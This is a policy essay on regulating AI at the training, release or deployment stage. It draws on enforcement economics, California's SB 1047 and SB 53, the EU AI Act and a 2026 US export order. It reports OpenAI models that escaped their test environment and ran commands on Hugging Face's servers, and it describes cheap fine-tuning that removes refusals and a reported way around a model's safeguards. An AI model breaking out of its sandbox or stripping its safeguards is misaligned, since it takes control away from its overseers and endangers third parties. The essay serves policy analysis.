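# Regulating AI at Training, Release or Deployment: What Can Be Enforced, and What Firearms and Product Liability Show

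## The stages of an AI model's life and what makes a rule enforceable

Lawmakers can regulate an artificial intelligence (AI) model when a company trains it, when the company releases it, or when someone deploys it. Different people act at each stage, and a government can find some of them far more easily than others. A company that trains a leading model has offices, staff and a bank account, but a person who downloads the finished model and runs it at home may be unknown even to the company that made it. Much of the dispute over which stage to regulate stems from this difference.

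### What a model consists of

Most of the models that worry lawmakers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. The weights are the numbers inside the function. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard printed the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70b, which begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004. The code that runs the model came to fewer than 300 lines. It represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, multiplies those lists by the weights, adds up the results, and repeats this until it predicts the next word.

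A model is physically a large file and a short program. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing.

The file is also only part of what most people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that OpenAI made by combining several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, are in the surrounding system, so a person who obtains only the weights doesn't get them.

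### From training to use

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning an enormous amount of text, images or audio. In pre-training, the first phase of training, the model's weights start as random numbers. The training program feeds in part of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across billions or trillions of examples. The phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The actors at this stage are the developer and, sometimes, a second company that rents out the chips.

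Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the finished weights. The developer is the first to do it, to turn a predictor of words into something that answers questions and refuses some of them. In 2024, Howard estimated that more than 99% of computing time goes into the base model, before any fine-tuning. That share has probably fallen since, because developers now use more computing time to train models to reason.

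Other people can also fine-tune a model if they have its weights. Howard's example is Qwen 2 72b, a Chinese model whose answers followed the Chinese government's line, including that Taiwan has never been a country. Outside developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time and published the result as Dolphin, which called Taiwan a sovereign state whose status is in dispute. The same technique can remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon.

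Release means handing the weights to others. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong because most developers keep the training data and training code private. Developers typically upload the weights to a repository such as Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as "one-directional", meaning that a developer can open a closed model at any time but nobody can close it again afterwards.

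Deployment means running the model as part of a working system. The deployer may be the developer, one of its customers, or an unrelated party who has downloaded the model. One deployment can also build on another. For example, OpenAI runs its models behind an application programming interface (API), a channel through which other companies' software sends requests, and those companies sell products that use it.

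With a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers, one firm typically trains the model, holds the weights, controls access and can change or stop the service. Open weights divide these powers among several parties. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that the law should give each party duties that match what it controls. In his account, the model developer controls testing and the decision to release, the repository controls what it stores and displays, the product builder controls which data and tools the system can touch, and the user controls deliberate misuse. Matching duties to control is attractive for a supply chain of businesses, but it offers less when the same private person fine-tunes the model, builds the system and misuses it.

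### Howard's definitions, and two cases that strain them

Lawmakers and researchers use "release" and "deployment" loosely, and Howard wrote his article partly to fix that, while California was debating SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. He defines release as "making the model weights and code available", whether free or for money, and deployment as "creating and running a system that uses the model weights and code", as part of an application or an API.

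Official texts define these terms differently from Howard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts giving customers access through an API as "model release", even if the weights stay private. Under California's law, to "deploy" is to make a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. That definition covers publishing the weights, which Howard calls release, but excludes a company's use of its own model, which Howard calls deployment. People who agree that the law should "regulate deployment" can therefore want opposite rules.

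A company's use of its own model is the first hard case. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code, change experimental software or start training runs. Howard's definition covers internal deployment, and he says safety gives no reason to treat it differently from external deployment.

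A rule triggered by deployment can be enforced only if somebody notices that deployment has happened. A public product generates user complaints, news coverage and outside research, but when a company uses a model internally, a regulator learns only what the company chooses to disclose. Training and deployment can also overlap. Howard accepts that a model can be in deployment while its training continues, if its outputs connect to outside systems, and a company whose model helps write the code for its own successor is doing something close to both at once.

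*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would run first inside the companies that develop them, and found that governance of such use seemed to be absent. California has since required large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively", a word that helps decide which internal uses count, and does not provide for any independent check on the summaries.

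The other hard case is a person who downloads a model's weights and runs them at home in a free program. On a literal reading, this person has created and is running a system, so this is deployment too, although Howard's examples (ChatGPT, Claude.ai, Perplexity and OpenAI's API) are all services run by companies. The EU's AI Act, however, excludes most home users. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity, so the Act's duties on deployers don't apply to most people running a model at home. The exception makes sense because it spares hobbyists from filing compliance reports. A fraudster working from home would have trouble claiming it, but a regulator would first have to discover the fraudster's activity.

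Howard recommends that lawmakers regulate deployment and leave release alone. He concedes that another developer could always remove the safeguards from open software, and that such regulation "can't actually control what people do". It can only make some conduct illegal, and how much that achieves depends on enforcement.

### Five questions about enforcement

Enforceability is how far the authorities can detect breaches of a rule, trace them to someone within reach, and punish or stop them in time to matter. It breaks down into five questions:

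- Can the authorities identify the party that the rule binds?
- Can they see a breach?
- Can the law reach that party?
- Does the expected penalty outweigh the gain from breaking the rule?
- Can anyone still prevent the harm, or undo it?

Identifying who runs a model and observing what it does are separate problems. A company that deploys a model internally is known, but outsiders can't see what it is running. If people use an open-weight model to produce a flood of fake videos, anyone can see the videos, but nobody can tell whose machine made them. Tse and colleagues note that a developer who has published weights can neither monitor their use nor trace misuse to a source, and that users can remove any labelling built into the model.

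Enforcement also depends on legal reach. China's rules on AI-generated content require outputs to keep to the "correct political direction", and Qwen's makers worked under those rules. Dolphin's developers published their altered version of Qwen openly. Chinese officials could have read its answers, but a developer outside China had little reason to fear those officials.

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) distinguishes three stages at which the law can step in: before an act, by preventing it; after the act, whether or not it does harm; and after harm has occurred. He argues that prevention becomes more attractive when the authorities cannot easily identify offenders or when offenders have little money to lose, because sanctions then work badly. For example, if people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch, the state can fence it off.

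Shavell also gives reasons for caution about prevention, which weigh against simply moving AI rules as early as possible. Prevention can be far too expensive, as putting a police officer in every car would be. It also suits cases where the state understands the danger better than the people it regulates. Where the state knows less, waiting for harm gives it evidence and avoids banning a whole class of acts because some of them are dangerous. An AI model has many harmless uses, so restricting access to it also keeps out many people who meant no harm.

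Harm quickly becomes harder to undo after a model is released. The EU's definition of a recall covers returning an AI system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A company can recall a hosted model by switching it off. If the weights have been published, a repository can delete its copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. But copies on private drives and other sites remain.

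A rule can still be worth having if some people break it. The economist Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, took the goal of enforcement to be the degree of compliance that a society believes it can afford. He observed that a state with enough police officers could identify almost every speeding car. No state pays for that many, yet speed limits are useful. An agency under orders to catch everyone will also convict more innocent people.

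The objection that some people will break a rule anyway is therefore weak by itself, but how weak depends on how much harm a single breach can do. A thousand undetected speeders are tolerable. California's SB 53 addresses much larger events. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. A rule against harm on that scale could fail because of a single breach, even if almost everyone complied.

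### When a penalty deters

The question of penalties has a standard treatment in economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that he first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. Let *Y* be the income from the offence, *f* the money value of the punishment, *p* the probability of conviction, and *U* the function that turns income into satisfaction. The expected utility of the offence is then

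*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

For someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk, satisfaction simply tracks money, and the expression reduces to *Y* − *pf*. Call the gain *G*: the income from the offence minus what the person could have earned lawfully. The offence no longer pays when

*p* × *f* > *G*.

In Stigler's example, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain fine of $100. To deter a violation, the penalty must therefore exceed the gain from it divided by the probability of punishment, so a small probability requires a very large penalty.

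The table uses invented figures for two offenders, a company and a user. The company skips a safety test it had publicly promised to run, which saves it money and time. The user breaks an imagined ban by running a model with its safeguards removed.

| Invented figures | Large company | Anonymous user |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the breach | $20 million | $2,000 |
| Probability of punishment | 60% | 1 in 10,000 |
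| Penalty | $50 million | $10,000 |
| Expected penalty | $30 million | $1 |
| Penalty needed to deter | over $33.3 million | over $20 million |

The penalty deters the company but not the user. The fines needed to deter them, shown in the bottom row, are not far apart, but a large company can pay $33 million and the user cannot pay $20 million. If the user owns $50,000 in all, the probability of punishment would have to rise above 4%, which is 400 times the assumed figure, before the threat of losing everything outweighed a gain of $2,000. Prison would not deter the user either. Becker values a prison sentence at the amount the offender would pay to avoid it, and if that amount is $1 million, the expected punishment is still only $100.

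Real penalties for companies can also be too small to deter violations. California caps the civil penalty under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, and violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Using the invented figures, a 60% chance of punishment gives a single maximum penalty an expected cost of $600,000, far below the $20 million saving. Bad publicity might make up some of the difference. A legislature can fix this by raising the cap, but it can't change the chance of catching an anonymous user just by amending a figure in a statute.

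Raising penalties for everyone can also weaken the incentive to stop at a lesser offence. Stigler pointed out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. If running an altered model were punished almost as severely as attacking a hospital with it, people who had already run one would have little legal reason not to go on to the attack. Becker also cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the size of the punishment did.

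Repeat offenders are somewhat more likely to be caught. If each offence leads to conviction with probability *p*, the chance of at least one conviction in *n* offences is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the hypothetical user would have about a 10% chance of being convicted after a thousand breaches. Stigler concluded that a rational criminal therefore prefers rare and very large offences. Someone who plans a single act of mass harm gives the police no pattern to learn from, and may not care about punishment.

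Rules about conduct can deter people too poor to pay for the harm they might cause, provided that somebody can observe the conduct. In Shavell's example, an act brings the actor a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only when harm occurs, it deters only actors with assets of at least 500, since 10% of 500 is 50. A fine of 100 that is certain to follow the act deters anyone with assets of at least 50. An inspector can check whether a company ran its tests, but the state would have to search people's homes or machines to check what they run on their own computers.

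### Three test cases

Three invented cases, A, B and C, will serve to try out the rules in later sections.

| Case | Who holds the weights | Who deploys the model | Who can see how people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hospital triage tool | A supplier | The hospital | The hospital, its staff and possibly the supplier |
| B: public chatbot | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| C: altered model at home | Anyone with a copy | The user | The user |

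In case A, an emergency department uses software that reads patients' notes and suggests whom doctors should see first. A medical software company built the tool on another firm's model. The hospital can lose its licence, its patients can complain, and if the tool ranks people badly, the records will probably show it.

Case B is a public chatbot whose developer, host and deployer are the same company. The users are strangers, and some intend harm, but every request passes through the company's servers, where the company can log it, refuse it or close the user's account.

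In case C, a person downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes away its refusals and runs it on a private machine, with nobody else involved in its use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI at the moment of use and found that fifteen rest on technology that commercial providers already run. This finding applies only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium skill, and he treats local use as a limit on what his ratings cover. Tse and colleagues warn that someone who has altered a model once can pass copies to other people, who need none of the skill it took to alter it.

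## The argument for regulating deployment and leaving release alone

Howard developed his case for regulating deployment over about a year, and investors, lawyers and other computer scientists have since taken up versions of it for their own reasons. He wrote the first instalment, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), in reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Several articles followed in June 2024. Together they rest on five premises:

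1. Weights do nothing until somebody runs them.
2. Anyone can change a released model cheaply, so nobody can assure its safety.
3. Harm occurs only when somebody deploys a model.
4. Existing law already covers harmful uses.
5. Rules on release would end open publication of the most capable models and concentrate power in a few companies.

The first three concern the technology and are close to true. They don't determine which stage to regulate, so the argument depends largely on the last two.

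### Where harm happens and where to prevent it

Howard argues that a model can't hurt anyone until a person connects it to something, such as a chat window or a benefits office. One of his examples is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme whose algorithm wrongly cut thousands of people off from social services. He adds that a model's potential for harm doesn't necessarily depend on its size. A rule on deployment could cover a scheme like Robodebt, which a rule based only on computing power would miss.

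But the place where harm happens need not be the best place to prevent it. In Shavell's reservoir example, the fence goes up before anyone has polluted the water. Howard reasons the same way about other equipment. In 2023, he suggested that if a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, the answer would be to harden all such printers, which he considered a smaller and less invasive job than restricting all the world's computers. Yet a DNA printer, like a file of weights, does nothing until somebody uses it. His case for leaving the weights unregulated therefore rests on comparing the burdens of different restrictions, and the result depends on how dangerous the model is and how well the other defences work.

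An incident in July 2026 also makes the third premise harder to apply. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, recounts how OpenAI's models, during an internal cybersecurity test, chained together several previously unknown software flaws, escaped their test environment and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Howard could call this deployment because the models' outputs reached outside systems, but OpenAI had built the test environment to prevent that. A rule that applied only from deployment would have taken effect at about the time the harm began.

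### What cheap alteration proves

The evidence for the second premise is strong. Leonard Lin, a developer, put politically sensitive questions to the Chinese model Qwen 2 and to Dolphin, a version of it altered by brief fine-tuning. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, Qwen answered that they were a complete lie made up by people with ill intentions. Dolphin answered that the government had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities, and mentioned reports of torture. Howard says a few hours of fine-tuning on one modest computer can entirely change the behaviour of any model.

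Howard (2024) argues in *Politicians can't change math* that no developer can therefore vouch for a model after release. He imagines a law that makes microwave manufacturers promise that their ovens will be harmless even after customers modify them by up to 25%. No manufacturer would sell an oven on those terms, so people would have to take their food to a microwaving service.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that even an unaltered model with perfect safeguards would be open to misuse, because it lacks context. A phishing email may only tell the recipient about a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so it could only refuse all phishing emails by refusing to write any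 emails. An essay in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that certifying AI before deployment can't cover how a system will behave with a tool that doesn't exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use instead, which requires somebody able to watch the system.

These arguments rule out a guarantee of safety before release, but a developer may still learn something useful by then. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and they want testers to keep attacking models to get early warning of new criminal capabilities. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, which seems right. A test showing that a model can plan a cyberattack from start to finish is informative even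 if nobody can predict who will use the model.

The fact that models are easy to alter is also a reason to regulate release, at least for models that could do very serious damage. If users can remove safeguards in an afternoon, the decision to publish is the last point at which anyone can control who gets the capability.

Howard came close to accepting this. On 17 June 2024, he wrote that leaving release out of the law would not reduce safety, though he conceded in the same article that such regulation can't control what people do. Two days later, he wrote that shifting the duty to those who use a model "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm". It would only stop well-meaning people from causing harm by accident. He described the choice between more control, with large models available only inside big technology companies, and wider access, with more good and bad people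 able to use them fully, as a question of values. Someone can reasonably prefer wider access, but that means accepting some extra misuse, and how much is acceptable depends on what the model can do.

### Existing law

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, gives the version of the argument favoured by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, he writes, the law holds the attacker responsible and doesn't dictate how to make hammers. Lawmakers likewise put no burdens on the internet's basic protocols and acted against people who used them unlawfully. He argues that fraud, civil rights and consumer protection laws contain no exception for AI, so governments should enforce them and give prosecutors the technical training they need. An essay in IEEE Spectrum makes the same recommendation in its title, *Don't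 Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*.

Perault is right about a large class of harms. A company that screens job applicants with a discriminatory model breaks the same law as one that discriminates by hand, and investigators can demand its records. The hospital in case A is in a similar position. But a law against mass murder does little to deter someone who expects to escape punishment or doesn't care about it, and training prosecutors helps only after the police have a suspect. In *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Stuart Russell, Bin Yu, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers asked what the "application" is when a malicious person with no regard for the law uses a model to do massive damage. They agreed that the criminal should be responsible, but denied that this leaves the developer with no responsibility.

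Under existing law, developers can be liable as well as users. Howard wrote in 2023 that the maker of a general-purpose tool doesn't get into trouble for what others do with it, but later in the essay he made an exception for makers who were negligent or contributed directly. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047, relied on that exception. In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), addressed to the two startup investors, he pointed out that injured people could already sue a model's developer under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Leaving everything to existing law is therefore a different policy from regulating deployment alone.

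Regulating use is not necessarily lighter than regulating models. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* warns that it often gives the law a far broader scope. A rule for the largest models binds a handful of companies, but a rule for uses can bind every employer, bank and school that buys a product built on one of those models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers as companies, on the ground that rules for models and rules for uses may both miss the most distinctive risks of advanced AI. Such a law could cover how a company tests and secures its models before anyone outside has access, which Perault's approach would leave largely unregulated.

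### Open models and the concentration of power

Howard worries mainly that requiring AI models to be safe would concentrate power. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in everyone's hands, so such a requirement would leave the public with a narrow service such as ChatGPT while a few companies kept the full model. Their staff could fine-tune it, study its workings and use it to build the next one, and everybody else would fall further behind. He thinks the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state.

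In the same essay, he argues that control would fail. Thieves could copy the weights, any large company could spend the $100 million or so needed to train its own model, and volunteers with gaming hardware could train one together over the internet. This is in tension with his prediction that the companies would keep a monopoly. If hackers post stolen weights for anyone to copy, as he expects, the monopoly won't last long, and if it does last, the controls have worked to some extent. Howard could answer that leaks would reach criminals and rich firms first and law-abiding users last. That is plausible, and a better objection to a ban than either prediction alone.

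The objection is weaker against lighter rules, such as a duty to test a model and take reasonable precautions, which restricts publication only if the tests find something serious. Perault's complaint that rules on development crush startups also depends on which models the rules cover. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

Stout, who writes for the law and economics site Truth on the Market, argues that a ban on open models would protect a few American companies from competition and deprive defenders of cheap tools. He thinks local open models may be the only affordable way to run phishing detection and similar checks on billions of devices. He wrote this a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptics rated about level with the best public models of early 2026.

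Howard warned in 2024 that restrictions in California would make Americans rely on Chinese models. California never imposed the restrictions he feared, but a leading open model, Kimi K3, still came from China, which complicates his prediction. One state's rule on release probably could neither have kept that capability out of circulation nor ended open models.

### How the proposals differ

People who say "regulate use" do not all want the same law. The table compares four proposals and shows what each could do about the person in case C, who runs an altered model at home.

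| Proposal | Who carries the duties | Effect in case C |
|---|---|---|
| Howard | Anyone who deploys a system above a compute threshold, including inside a company | The user has a legal duty and can ignore it |
| Perault | Anyone who breaks existing law | Prosecution, if the police find the user |
| Stout | Mainly companies that provide access to models | None directly, since no company provides access |
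| Narayanan and Kapoor | Hosts of models, and those who defend likely targets | Defences at the target still work |

Howard's proposal is much stricter than Perault's. He would have kept most of SB 1047's approach but applied its duties to deployed systems, with testing, human oversight and monitoring. In *Politicians can’t change math*, he was even willing to make developers responsible for how other people use a model, as long as nobody has modified it. That would in effect regulate release, though a criminal could end the developer's responsibility with a few hours of fine-tuning.

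Stout would "police the API". He thinks the companies providing access may be the least-cost avoiders, meaning those who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, because they see account creation, payments and patterns of requests. His main example is distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A provider can evidently trace abuse of its own service, but a lot of abuse can occur before it does.

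Narayanan and Kapoor also want hosts to monitor and report misuse, whether the model is open or closed. Most of the defences they propose protect the targets of attacks. An email scanner, for example, can block a phishing message without identifying the model that wrote it. Theirs is therefore the only one of the four proposals that still helps when nobody can identify the user. They admit that such defences place a great burden on the rest of society, and they think developers have a moral duty to bear some of it, but they see no legal way to make developers do so.

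They would also judge open release separately for each kind of misuse, by asking how much risk it adds beyond that from existing tools. They rated the added risk as low for automated detection of software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without consent. The software rating predates the break-in at Hugging Face and needs redoing for current models.

### SB 1047

This disagreement became a dispute over a specific bill, California's SB 1047. Wiener writes in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that he introduced the bill in February 2024, after publishing an outline the previous September. The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), and the legislature approved the final text in late August.

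That text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It set duties at several stages:

- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests.
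- Before public release or any use beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent it. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure costing at least $500 million.
- If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not use the model or make it available.
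- From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

The Attorney General could sue, and for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a covered model trained from scratch, the maximum would exceed $10 million, over ten times the cap in SB 53, which California passed a year later.

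Howard objected in June, when the bill was still changing. The draft defined an "artificial intelligence model" as something that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. He argued that a base model only predicts missing words, so the bill would cover hardly any large models. If the courts read the definition more broadly, he argued, the bill would block the open release of every model above the threshold, because no developer could show that a model anyone could alter was safe.

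Howard published a correction two days later, *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047 …* (2024). The Assembly's privacy committee had told him the wording came from another bill, AB 2885, whose drafters had combined definitions from around the world. Those definitions all described a system. Howard took this as support for changing "model" to "system" throughout SB 1047. The legislature instead attached the definition to "artificial intelligence" in general and left the duties on models. This dealt with the drafting problem but rejected his policy.

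Howard's other objection was that open developers could not comply. He relied partly on a sentence in Wiener's letter, where Wiener wrote that he had crafted "this aspect of the bill" so that open source developers could comply. Howard applied the sentence to the whole bill, but Wiener was referring only to the shutdown duty, which ended once a model left the developer's possession. Wiener also said that developers had to take reasonable steps to reduce catastrophic risk but did not have to eliminate it.

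Howard was right that the June draft put a heavy burden on original developers. Wiener had proposed to release them from responsibility only if someone else fine-tuned the model with more than 25% of the original computing power, but Dolphin had needed only about 0.03% of the training time. The California Legislature's final text replaced that proportion with fixed amounts. Anyone whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations became the developer of a new covered model. The literal definition of a "derivative" in that text leaves out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. That may be a drafting error, since the bill also required the original developer's tests to address later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

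Dangerous open models remained a difficulty, because if users can remove every safeguard, reasonable care may mean not publishing the weights. Russell and colleagues accepted this, writing that liability would encourage developers to hold back open models where the risks were "real and unreasonable". Howard and the bill's supporters largely agreed that the bill would discourage the release of such models, but the supporters wanted this precaution, whereas Howard saw it as a ban on the best open models.

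Howard had written that rules on release would help firms that keep their weights private, but companies' positions on the bill did not follow that division. Google and OpenAI opposed it alongside Meta, which publishes weights, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). One likely reason is that the bill also regulated training and hosted services. In a letter about the bill, Mozilla (2024) asked lawmakers to match each party's responsibility to its ability to cause or mitigate harm.

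Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, giving two main reasons (Newsom, 2024). He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone had deployed a system in a high-risk environment or used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

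Only the second reason supports deployment rules. The first is an objection to the threshold, which a legislature could meet by regulating more models. Newsom also rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting, and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. His message doesn't mention open weights. His test of a high-risk environment would cover the hospital in case A, but not a person using a model at home to build a weapon, because a regulator wouldn't think to list that setting.

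## Deployment rules where a company runs the model

Deployment rules work best when a company runs the model on its own servers, as with the public chatbot in case B, because a regulator then knows where to send an order. The US government sent such an order in June 2026. That summer, AI agents also broke into other organisations' computers from inside OpenAI, although no product had been launched.

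### What a host can do

A law can require a host to check who its customers are, record and monitor their use, block some requests, update its safeguards, and withdraw a model.

Customer checks are probably the weakest of these powers at present. Opening an account with a cloud AI service usually requires an email address and a form, and the R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes that commercial software easily disguises a user's location. A law could require identity documents, as banking law does, but this would reduce privacy, and a verified customer could still forward the answers to anyone. Many people also use a model through another firm's product. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises businesses to look for every internal tool that sends requests to a restricted model, because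 foreign staff may be using the model indirectly.

Records help a host find abuse that it failed to stop. Anthropic keeps customer data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards, and it concedes that customers dislike this. Records matter even more for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that existing incident reports contain too little information to explain what an agent did, and they give users' prompts as an example of what investigators need.

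Hosts block requests with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who slipped past them would usually reach only harmless material. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to use a hosted model to respond, but the model's safeguards got in the way and the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access. Such programmes need good customer checks, so a host that knows its customers can block fewer requests.

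### Duties on organisations that use AI

An organisation that uses a model for decisions often doesn't run it. The EU's AI Act calls such an organisation a deployer and gives it duties of its own if the use is "high-risk". Annex III lists these uses by purpose, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, and the triage of emergency patients, so it covers the hospital's tool in case A.

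Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the supplier's instructions, put trained staff with authority in charge of oversight, and use suitable input data. It must monitor the tool and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the tool is dangerous, it must stop using the tool and tell the supplier and the authorities. A public hospital must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although each member state decides whether to fine public bodies.

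These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, largely because the technical standards that companies would rely on were not ready. Under the amended Act, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A hospital that installs a triage tool in December 2026 therefore has no high-risk duties under the Act yet.

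Colorado retreated further. Its 2024 law would have required employers, lenders and others to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems and to assess those systems' effects. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with SB 26-189, which begins on 1 January 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people that an automated system influenced an important decision about them, explaining an unfavourable result, and offering human review.

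Both governments easily found the employers and hospitals they wanted to regulate, but hesitated over the burden on those organizations. Hyperdimensional predicted this difficulty for laws that apply to every use of AI.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. A small group of trusted partners got Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to use for defensive cybersecurity.

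Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the US Commerce Department. Such a letter privately imposes an export licence requirement on one company, with immediate effect. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for everyone. Both were offline within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

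The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few simple flaws and produced one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government published no comparable evidence.

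On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

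The episode shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. Legal force seems to have mattered, because Anthropic had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It complied with the order the same night, though it called the order a mistake.

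However, the order was poorly targeted. Commerce wanted to block foreigners but also blocked Americans, and an American with access could have passed answers abroad at any time. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone could get the reported capability elsewhere. The order also barred some of the staff who might have fixed the problem, and it hurt customers. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Legion, a legal technology firm that had used Fable 5 for three days, sued the government and said that each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive.

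### Was the order lawful?

Export law mostly controls the transfer of goods, software and technical information, but someone who uses a hosted model never obtains its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the Commerce Department did not already have that power.

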